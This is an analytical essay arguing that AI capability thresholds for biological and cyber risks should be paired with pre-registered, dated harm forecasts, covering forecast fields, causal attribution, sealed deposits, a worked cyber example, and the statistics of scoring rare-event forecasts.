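# Pre-registered harm forecasts for AI capability thresholds

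## Capability thresholds and the forecast they leave out

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that calls for safeguards, restrictions or a halt. The companies that build the most advanced models have published such thresholds since 2023. Some concern dangers that nobody has yet seen at full scale, such as an amateur making a biological weapon with a model's help. A harm forecast is a dated, numerical prediction of what will happen in the world if a threshold marks a real danger. Pre-registering the forecast means recording it, along with the rule for judging it, before anyone knows the outcome. Every threshold is a guess about where danger begins, and a pre-registered forecast would help people tell afterwards whether the guess was good, which hardly anyone can do at present.

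### If-then commitments

A capability threshold is part of a conditional promise. If an AI model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls these promises if-then commitments in a primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. His example is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Under the commitment, the developer may release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can meet neither condition should not keep the model, which probably means pausing development once warning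 signs appear.

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky also made a political case for commitments of this form. People who expect the dangerous ability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can sign the same commitment, because the first group expects it to take effect and the second expects to do little beyond testing. This works because neither side has to give a date or a number, but it also means the commitment contains nothing that could later show which side was right.

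That December, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six thresholds, which he calls tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for automating AI research. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He observed that companies had published their own tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, but excused this because thorough research might have taken years. His own list had the same weakness, since most of the six rested on exploratory work about how the harm would come about, none of which had yet become an in-depth public report.

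The use of capability thresholds has spread. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published company policies and found that nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting release and eight set conditions for halting development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites that count and adds that new legislation, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, increasingly requires such policies.

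A coordinated halt in training would apply the same logic to all developers. Governments or companies would agree on a threshold, and once any model crossed it, every party would stop training more capable models until it could meet an agreed safety standard. Company policies fall well short of this, and one company has moved away from a commitment to halt alone. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was committed to pausing whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewrite by the research institute GovAI, the unconditional commitments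 still include filters, access controls and security at the chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if one of its models crosses its threshold for automating AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold that outsiders can audit. A halt agreement would need one too, with better grounds for where it is set. Filtering dangerous questions is far less disruptive than stopping the training of new models everywhere, so a misplaced threshold would be a much more serious mistake in a halt agreement.

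### The biological thresholds and the models that crossed them

Anthropic has two biological thresholds, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. CB-1, the lower one, covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits work on novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Perhaps a few hundred people have that expertise.

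OpenAI has a similar pair of thresholds. A model reaches its High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Its Critical level covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can do the whole job without a human. Google DeepMind's first version, which Karnofsky quotes, described a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". Its later version uses the phrase "low to medium resourced actors". Anterola and colleagues conclude that the three lower thresholds mean roughly the same thing, though they warn that the agreement is only textual. All three concern uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other tools.

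Developers first declared these thresholds met as a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, and acted as if it had. In the company's trial, participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with the model as without it. That August OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High level, but treated it as High. Both decisions were sensible given the doubt, but neither was a prediction that attacks would follow, so they are hard to test against what happened later.

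Reaching the lower threshold became routine in 2026, and debate shifted to the upper one. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in April. That month, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that CB-1 was worded too loosely to judge confidently whether a model passed it. It added that, on a literal reading of CB-2, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic reworded CB-2 on May 26, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

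Anthropic's next judgments used that new wording and were less certain. In June it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities but judged that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" because, without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still added protections against both kinds of threat, as the forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out in arguing for extra steps between the two thresholds. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", on Mythos 5.1 in September.

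Anthropic released the newest Claude in November 2026 in two versions. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again judged that the CB-2 threshold had not been met. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, agrees with the verdict but asks for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". This is a fair complaint, because the threshold can drift upwards as models improve if nobody knows which test result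 would cross it.

Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top threshold for cyber abilities. By the release on September 3, 2026, OpenAI was no longer in doubt, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the first of its models to reach that level.

### What is missing

Documents like these describe what a model can do and what its developer must do next, but not what harm to expect in the world, and by when, if the danger is real. Anthropic comes close to filling this gap. Its policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its threat models, its evidence about what the models can do, its safeguards, the risk that remains after them, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. A part headed "Looking forward" covers plans for monitoring, but the policy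 does not require a dated forecast of harm. Each report must also look back at changed safety practices, decisions to use new models internally, and missed goals, but it does not have to compare an earlier estimate of risk with what then happened.

That finding covers one company's policy, and other frameworks, laws or halt proposals may differ. Some already contain parts of a forecast. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which someone could estimate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A forecaster could count events of that size, but a forecast would also need a probability and a deadline.

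Developers have reasons for leaving out harm forecasts. Anthropic writes that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance even which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and predicting attacks is harder than choosing tests. For biology, Anterola and colleagues add that nobody can check a risk model against attacks that have never happened. This second problem is serious, but it only affects how much confidence a forecast deserves when it is published. Forecasts with deadlines create a record to check, even if the first ones are poor.

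### The proposal

Every capability threshold set by a developer or a halt agreement should come with a published harm forecast. Suppose a company announces in January 2027 that its new model meets the lower biological threshold. It forecasts an 8% chance that a deliberate biological attack somewhere will kill more than 50 people by the end of 2030 if models of this ability are in wide use, and a 2% chance if AI makes no difference. As an earlier sign, it forecasts a 50% chance, against 20% without AI, that by the end of 2028 prosecutors in a listed group of countries will have charged at least five people with trying to make a biological weapon. It also names the outside body that will do the counting. These figures are invented, and choosing real ones is hard, but in January 2029 anyone could look up the number of charges and see which forecast it fits better.

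The forecast numbers have to be recorded before the outcome is known because people are good at explaining events afterwards. If five years pass without an attack, supporters of the threshold can credit the safeguards, and sceptics can say the danger was imaginary. If an attack happens, supporters can feel vindicated, and sceptics can argue that the attacker would have succeeded without AI. Any of these responses could be sincere and correct.

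Medical researchers faced a version of this problem decades ago. If a trial measures twenty outcomes for a drug that does nothing, and each outcome has an independent 5% chance of looking like a success, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who may pick the main outcome after seeing the data can therefore usually report a success. To address this, researchers use trial registries to record what they'll measure and which result they'll treat as the main one before they enroll the first patient. The leading medical journals have required registration for publication since 2005. Psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s, after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Some psychology journals now accept a study based on its plan, before the researchers have collected any data.

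Researchers have begun to call for pre-registration in AI safety, though for experiments rather than forecasts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls it essential for studies of harmful uplift, since their results can influence decisions about release. The paper proposes that national AI safety institutes host a secure registry, where independent reviewers could examine a study's methods before it starts without sensitive details becoming public. Behavioural science usually puts avoiding false alarms ahead of avoiding missed effects, but the paper reverses this priority because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends that studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and that researchers call a model safe only if they can show that its effect lies within limits fixed beforehand.

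Anthropic has done something similar. It registered a threshold of two-fold uplift for its expert trials in advance, so everyone knew what the threshold was, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and that the company reported no confidence intervals, so a result that close to the threshold may not be very informative.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose fitting a statistical model to past trials and using it to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on public tests, which are far cheaper to run than trials with people. This method would predict how much a model helps someone at a task. A harm forecast also has to cover whether anyone then attempts an attack and whether it succeeds, both of which depend on many other factors.

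### Two kinds of calibration

"Calibrated" has two meanings in this subject, and confusing them causes trouble. A calibrated threshold is set close to the level of ability at which the danger it names begins. If it is too low, developers add safeguards or halt development before the danger exists, and if it is too high, the harm occurs before the threshold is reached. A calibrated forecaster is a person or group whose stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 10% of the events to which they assign a 10% probability occur.

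A threshold can be well placed even if its forecast is poor, and vice versa. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.1% chance of a mass-casualty attack if models pass a threshold, against 2% if AI makes no difference. The forecast may be excellent, and it suggests that the threshold is too low. An overconfident forecaster might instead attach a 60% chance of an attack to a well-placed threshold where the true figure was 8%. Several years without an attack would then discredit the forecaster, and many people would wrongly conclude that the threshold had failed as well.

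Judging a forecaster's calibration also takes dozens of resolved questions. A forecast about a rare attack provides only one, so most of the forecaster's record has to come from other subjects where events are more common.

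## What a checkable harm forecast contains

A harm forecast is checkable if a stranger who reads it years later would reach the same verdict on it as the person who wrote it. Earthquake scientists already work to this standard. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) describes eighteen forecasts that researchers submitted to a testing centre at ETH Zurich for an experiment in Italy, which an international collaboration launched in August 2009. The forecasts covered the next five or ten years. Such forecasts give the expected number of earthquakes for each combination of place, period and magnitude. The collaboration's standard tests use only data gathered after a forecast is submitted (*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, 2024). A forecast of harm from AI also needs a place, a period and a magnitude, and it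 has to address cause, which seismologists can mostly ignore.

### Five fields

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) lists five things a conditional forecast must specify. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if a stated condition holds. Abaluck wants regulators to use such forecasts as triggers in their own right, because a model's demonstrated abilities may be a poor guide to danger. His list works just as well for a forecast attached to a capability threshold.

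In his example of a biological disaster, the condition is that OpenAI gives customers general access to a model called GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced safeguards such as identity checks for high-risk biology questions. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people. The deadline is June 1, 2029, and the geographic scope is worldwide. The last field, the model's causal role, requires that access to GPT-7 be a "but-for or substantial contributing factor".

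Abaluck asks for forecasts as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, exchanges where people trade on whether events will happen. That precision requires detailed terms. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2022) sets out a contract on whether the US government will forgive student debt. The terms require a benefit of at least $5,000, list the eligibility limits a scheme may have, name the two federal offices whose records count, and give examples of measures that would and would not qualify.

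By that standard, Abaluck's example still has gaps. The forecast would cover more than two years of use if OpenAI released GPT-7 in January 2027, but only one if the release came in May 2028. The probability should differ a great deal between the two cases, so the forecast period ought to start on the day of release. It is also unclear whether an epidemic that starts in May 2029 and kills its millionth victim that autumn would meet the deadline.

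A forecast's wording matters most when an event almost fits it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a restriction on safety grounds, but it did not count because both models had already been released. The institute had written its rule beforehand, so it did not have to argue about the answer.

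The unit of harm needs the same care. For severe harms, a forecast of how many events will exceed a fixed size is much easier to check than a forecast of total losses. The $1 billion damage figure in California's SB 53 applies to a single incident, while *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the yearly total for the whole world. Anterola and colleagues put that estimate at about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and warn that the two quantities are not directly comparable. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central estimate, too little to detect in the total, but one more billion-dollar attack would be noticeable in a list of such attacks.

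### What counts as caused by AI

The causal field is the hardest to write. A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. A substantial contributing factor plays a real part in the harm, even if the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose an attacker gets advice from GPT-7 that he would otherwise have found more slowly in a library. GPT-7 is then a substantial contributing factor but not a but-for cause. Abaluck's wording accepts either, so this attack would count even though restricting the model would not have prevented it.

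The but-for test suits a threshold better because a threshold concerns added danger. But the test fails for a single named model when several companies sell similar ones. If the attacker would have switched to a rival's model, GPT-7 was not a but-for cause, and the rival could make the same argument about its own model. Every developer could clear itself this way, even if the attack would have been impossible without AI. The forecast should therefore compare the real world with one in which no available model has the ability.

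Even then, a judge would need evidence that may not exist, such as the attacker's conversations with the model and some idea of what he would have done without it. Forecasters have found several ways around this, all with drawbacks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in 19 countries up to July 1, 2026, and a two-hour outage was enough to count as disruption. An attack counted as AI-enabled if credible reports called it that or something similar. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as No. A rule like this is easy to apply, but it measures how reporters describe attacks. As attackers take up AI for routine work, more attacks will get the label, including many that would have succeeded without AI.

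The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted an event under every cause that applied, so an AI-invented biological weapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. This avoids disputes about the main cause but does not show whether AI made a difference. A rule from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, comes closer to measuring whether a cause made a difference. Forecasters predicted how many deadly outbreaks would start with a laboratory escape, but an outbreak's origin can be impossible to establish. A panel of experts would therefore estimate the probability of an escape for each outbreak that killed at least 1,000 people, and a 30% probability would count as 0.3 of an event.

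A forecast can also omit the causal field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, whether or not AI played a part. They gave one estimate assuming certain AI abilities and one without them, and the difference represented AI's effect. This is the cleanest approach if the events are common enough for a change in their rate to be visible. For rare events, a panel's fractions are better than nothing, and a careful forecast can use both methods.

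### Conditional probability and causal effect

The gap between two conditional forecasts can be very different from the effect of the condition, though people readily treat them as the same. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance of serious international tension over the next few years. In tense times, companies rush and release models without safeguards 80% of the time, and the chance of a major attack is 10%. In calm times, the figures are 20% and 2%. Safeguards have no effect in this example.

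Suppose calm and tense times are equally likely, and the chance of an attack is 2% in calm times and 10% in tense ones, with or without safeguards. Companies release without safeguards 20% of the time in calm times and 80% of the time in tense ones. The chance of an attack given a release without safeguards is then (0.5 × 0.8 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 2%) ÷ 0.5, or 8.4%. Given a release with safeguards, it is (0.5 × 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 2%) ÷ 0.5, or 3.6%. Both forecasts are correct, but a regulator who attributed the difference to safeguards would wrongly conclude that they more than halve the risk. The overall risk is 6% whatever the companies do. The forecasts differ because safeguards are more common in calm times, and the calm makes attacks rarer.

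Statisticians write P(harm | release) for the chance of harm in cases where a release happens, for whatever reason, and P(harm | do(release)) for the chance of harm if somebody makes the release happen regardless of circumstances. A decision about safeguards depends on the second quantity.

The gap between a survey's harm forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress may not be entirely due to AI. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But a world with rapid progress might also have more online commerce or weaker policing, which could account for some of the $24 billion gap. The institute claims only that such comparisons "partially identify" the added risk.

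Abaluck accepts that forecasts of causal effects would be more useful for decisions. He settles for conditional forecasts because the effect of a regulation depends so heavily on its details, and he thinks they can still show that some action is needed. That is reasonable for a general alarm, but not enough for a capability threshold, which already specifies the action. One remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that a coin toss decided whether the model was released with safeguards. Knowing that the model has safeguards would then give them no other information about the world, so they would at least be estimating the effect of the safeguards.

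### The baseline and the safeguards

The baseline is the rate of harm expected if the AI capability made no difference. Without it, readers of a forecast of five attacks cannot tell whether AI is expected to add four of them or none. Published thresholds often leave it out. Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as specifying a comparison with a world "without generative AI", and both of OpenAI's cyber thresholds as specifying no comparison.

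Past rates are the natural starting point for a baseline, but people disagree about which events to count. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters argued over whether to count only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons, or also attempts and suspected uses. According to Williams, most counted only events that would have met the question's terms. This gave a past rate of zero for most of the biological weapons questions. Zero is a poor forecast for something that could happen, so a baseline for rare harms rests largely on judgement. Forecasters have to register it along with the main forecast. Otherwise, a supporter of the threshold could lower the baseline after a quiet period to make a single attack look like a surge.

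A harm forecast can turn out wrong because it prompts safeguards. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show this with a stylised case from Covid-19. Policy makers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Many infections always occur without distancing and never occur with it. A 90% forecast therefore leads to distancing and few infections, while a 10% forecast leads to no distancing and many infections. No single number can be right, but the forecaster can instead give a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it, and both forecasts remain correct whatever the policy makers do.

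A threshold needs separate forecasts for a release with safeguards and a release without them. These forecasts work as long as they affect the outcome only through the release policy and nothing else influences both the policy and the outcome. A biosecurity survey had this structure. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% as a baseline, 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a demanding laboratory task, and 0.4% if AI did so but AI companies and DNA suppliers had safeguards.

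Only one of the two forecasts can be tested. If OpenAI released GPT-7 with strong safeguards, nobody could test Abaluck's biological forecast. Incentives are another problem, because Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules, which normally reward honest probabilities, can fail if the forecast influences what people do. A forecaster who is scored only on the condition that occurs might exaggerate the danger of the other to steer people towards the condition that is easier to predict. A developer has stronger motives to distort its forecasts than a good score, so it should not be the only forecaster of harm from its own models.

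### Early signs, sources and verdicts

A forecast should include leading indicators so that people can learn whether a threshold was right without waiting for a catastrophe. These are more frequent, less severe events, or measurements expected to change before the main harm occurs. Each indicator needs its own number and date.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding good indicators. They asked 24 people, most of them experts on AI and existential risk, which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that risk. Both estimates matter, because an event that would change a forecast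 a lot is still a poor indicator if it almost certainly won't happen. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

A harm forecast should state in advance how much a given indicator result would change the expected harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters did this for a laboratory trial of AI help. If a repeat of the trial found five-fold uplift, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be twice as likely, though with only eight forecasters the exact multiple means little. Even a good indicator may resolve little disagreement. In the Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, two camps with very different estimates of existential risk looked for questions that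 would bring them together, and they expected one of the best to close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap by 2030.

A forecast must name its data source, or each side will use its own. Poor data also makes forecasts less precise. The Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* gives a central estimate of 341 British ransomware attacks, but with a wide range, partly because victims report attacks inconsistently and there is little earlier data. Kalshi's contract contains two provisions worth copying. Revisions to the official record after the expiry date do not affect the result, and the exchange may name a new source if the old one becomes unreliable.

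Judges resolve a forecast by deciding, under rules fixed in advance, whether the forecast event happened. They should have no stake in the threshold, which rules out the developer and the body that set the threshold. Publishing the judges' names with the forecast makes it harder to pick friendly ones later.

The last field is the result that would count against the threshold, and authors have more reason to leave it out than any other field. It should cover both a threshold set too high and one set too low. If the threshold is too low, harm would stay at the baseline while models above the threshold are in wide use without safeguards.

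### Sealed forecasts

A detailed public forecast might help attackers, for example by listing the most likely routes to a biological attack with a probability for each. For this reason, the 2022 tournament asked its questions on catastrophic pathogens in separate surveys that collected only numerical forecasts, rather than in the main event, where participants wrote down and discussed their reasons.

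Forecasters can avoid most of the danger of helping attackers by publishing only totals and depositing their reasoning, which is the sensitive part, under seal. An attacker could not learn how to carry out an attack from a forecast that the expected number will rise from three to nine. The developer's announcement that its model has passed a threshold already reveals that the model could help. Abaluck's forecasting models would release only probabilities to the public and keep "sealed explanatory records" for regulators. Kalshi similarly filed its student debt contract with public terms and three confidential appendices.

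A forecaster can prove the date of a secret document without asking anyone to trust the registry that holds it. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives the same string. The forecaster adds a long random number to the file, publishes the string, and then releases the file after the deadline. Anyone can then recompute the string to confirm that the file has not changed. Without the random number, outsiders could guess likely forecasts and test each guess against the string.

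Someone could exploit sealing by depositing ten contradictory forecasts and opening only the one that came true, so a registry has to list every deposit and open them all on the agreed date. Until then, a fully sealed forecast cannot help anyone decide whether a halt is justified. The sensible compromise is to publish the totals, the rules and the judges' names, and to seal only the explanation.

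### A worked example for a cyber threshold

Suppose the parties to a halt agreement set a cyber threshold in January 2027 and publish a forecast with it. Everything in the table, including the test, is invented.

| Field | Entry (all details and figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A model succeeds in 90% of attacks on a standard set of well-defended test networks, with no human help |
| Condition | By December 31, 2027, at least one model above the threshold is available to the public |
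| Outcome and severity | Cyberattacks that each cause at least $1 billion in direct losses, in 2027 dollars |
| Period | January 1, 2028 to December 31, 2030 |
| Scope | Victims anywhere in the world; break-ins through one shared supplier count as one attack |
| Causal role | Every attack counts. For each, a panel also estimates the probability that losses would have stayed below $1 billion if no model above the threshold had existed |
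| Baseline | 3 attacks |
| Forecast without safeguards | 9 attacks, if anyone can obtain such a model without an identity check |
| Forecast with safeguards | 4 attacks, if every provider checks its customers' identities |
| Leading indicator | Attacks costing $100 million to $1 billion in 2028: 10 at baseline, 25 without safeguards, 12 with them. The judges report by June 30, 2029 |
| Data source | A public list of attacks, compiled from company accounts, insurers' estimates and government reports, and closed on June 30, 2031 |
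| Judges | Five named people with no income from AI developers and no part in setting the threshold |
| Evidence that the threshold is too low | 4 or fewer attacks without safeguards |
| Evidence that the threshold is too high | 4 or more attacks in 2027 before any model passes the threshold, if the panel attributes at least 2 of them to weaker models |

The indicator tracks smaller attacks of the kind this threshold concerns, which is breaking into networks. These should give a better early warning than the FBI's yearly total of reported losses. That total would have been easier to find, but it is the wrong measure because many of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main driver of those losses.

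The limit of four attacks assumes that attacks occur independently and at a steady rate. Four or fewer would then occur only about 5.5% of the time if the forecast of nine is right, but about 82% of the time if the baseline of three is right. This doesn't settle how many events a fair test needs, but four or fewer attacks would clearly be evidence against this threshold.

Conditions can change during the forecast period. A model might be available only with identity checks in 2028 and then leak, so that anyone could download it for the next two years. The judges would then compare the count with 4 × 1/3 + 9 × 2/3, or about 7.3 attacks. The parties should write this weighting rule down in 2027 too.

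The panel's estimates help detect a bad baseline. If the forecast without safeguards is right, there should be about nine attacks, and the panel's probabilities should add up to about six. If nine attacks happen but the probabilities add up to one, the baseline was probably too low, and the matching attack count does little to support the threshold.

The forecast is hardest to check if the safeguards are in place. With four attacks expected over three years, the chance of seeing four or fewer is about 63%, compared with 82% at baseline, so a count that low would hardly distinguish a dangerous model behind good safeguards from a harmless one. In that case the judges should not use the main count to reach a verdict on the threshold, and the forecast should say so from the start.

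## When an absence of harm counts against a threshold

In the invented cyber example, the forecast without safeguards was nine attacks in three years, so four or fewer in that time would be good evidence that the threshold was too low. Thresholds for biological catastrophes are much harder to test this way. Even worried experts expect far less than one catastrophe per decade, so a decade without one is roughly what everybody predicted, whatever they thought of the threshold.

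The likelihood ratio measures how much a record should change someone's belief that a danger is real. It is the probability of the observed record if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the danger, and a ratio above 1 is evidence for it. To update a starting probability, a reader converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

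### Ten quiet years

Suppose a forecast gives a 1.5% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths if the danger is real, against a baseline of 0.3%. Both figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey. If the years are independent, the chance of ten in a row without such an epidemic is 0.985¹⁰, or 0.86, if the danger is real, and 0.997¹⁰, or 0.97, if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.89. Ten such years would lower a 50% probability that the danger is real to 47%, a 90% probability to 89%, and a 10% probability to 9%.

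An epidemic would be much stronger evidence than a decade without one. The chance of at least one in ten years is 14% if the danger is real and 3% if it is not, a ratio of about 4.7, so an epidemic would raise a 50% probability that the danger is real to 83%. A decade without an epidemic has to change opinion much less because it is much more likely. If it could change opinion a lot, people would know in advance which way their view was about to change and should change it now.

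Each year without harm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988. At that rate, 20-to-1 evidence against the danger would take roughly 250 years to accumulate.

People who study war face a similarly long wait. Aaron Clauset asked whether the relative peace since the Second World War was a real change or a lucky run. His models indicate that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). Clauset told the magazine Nautilus that this figure uses only the size and frequency of wars, and that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might shorten the wait. Leading indicators can also shorten the wait for AI thresholds.

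Drawing conclusions before enough of this slow evidence has accumulated can be dangerous. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Before the accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of that happening was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record was only weak evidence for the managers' figure. Officials nevertheless treated each success as a reason to accept the same risks again, and their safety criteria gradually became less strict.

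### Three expected events

If events occur independently and a forecast expects λ of them, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). That chance is 37% with one expected event and 14% with two. Statisticians often call a result surprising if its chance is below 5%, and e^(−λ) falls to 5% when λ is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. A forecast must therefore predict about three events before their absence is surprising. A forecast of 1.5% a year would take 200 years to reach three expected events. Forecasts of higher probabilities, such as those Senator Richard Lugar collected in 2005 on attacks with weapons of mass destruction, are easier to test.

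The strength of the evidence also depends on the baseline. If a forecast expects three events and the baseline expects two, the chance of seeing none is 5% if the danger is real and 14% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is e^(−1), or 0.37, which is much weaker evidence than 20 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 requires the forecast to predict three more events than the baseline does. If the two differ by 1.2 percentage points a year, that takes 250 years instead of 200.

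Doctors use this arithmetic in reverse, to work out how high a risk could be when no harm has occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons who have seen no disaster in n operations that the risk could still be as high as 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A surgeon with 300 operations and no disaster can rule out a risk much above 1%. The formula works for n above 30, so ten quiet years require the exact calculation, which gives an upper limit of 26% a year, far above anything the biosecurity experts feared.

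Using that 26% in a decision for the sake of caution would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately conservative upper limit can backfire in later calculations, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can conflict. After ten years without an event, two common ones give yearly risks of 8.3% and 4.5%, and neither figure draws much on what is known about epidemics. The paper recommends including all available knowledge in the starting estimate and doing so openly. Whoever sets a threshold should therefore publish their starting odds. Readers with different odds can still apply the same likelihood ratio.

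### Scoring a forecast of something rare

The most common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. After a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225 and a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009. That difference of about 0.0002 is too small to tell a good forecaster from a bad one, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

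Both scores look very good because epidemics are rare. As *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will not score zero on average unless the events are certain or impossible. The best possible average score is about 0.015 if the true chance is 1.5%, and 0.25 for a coin toss. A forecaster can therefore get a very good score just by forecasting unlikely events.

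The Brier score also tends to favour people who dismiss rare events. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Stephen Jewson shows that if an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0% gets a better average score than one who says 25%, despite ruling out something that does sometimes happen. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show more generally, in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, that a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true yearly risk of an epidemic were 0.5%, a forecast of zero would beat a forecast of 1.5%.

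Jewson would instead score forecasts by their likelihood, the probability they gave to what actually happened. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of that probability, so a forecast of zero scores minus infinity if an epidemic occurs, and no later year can raise its total. The difference between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A year without an epidemic therefore favors a 0.3% forecast over a 1.5% forecast by 0.012, while a year with one favors the 1.5% forecast by 1.6.

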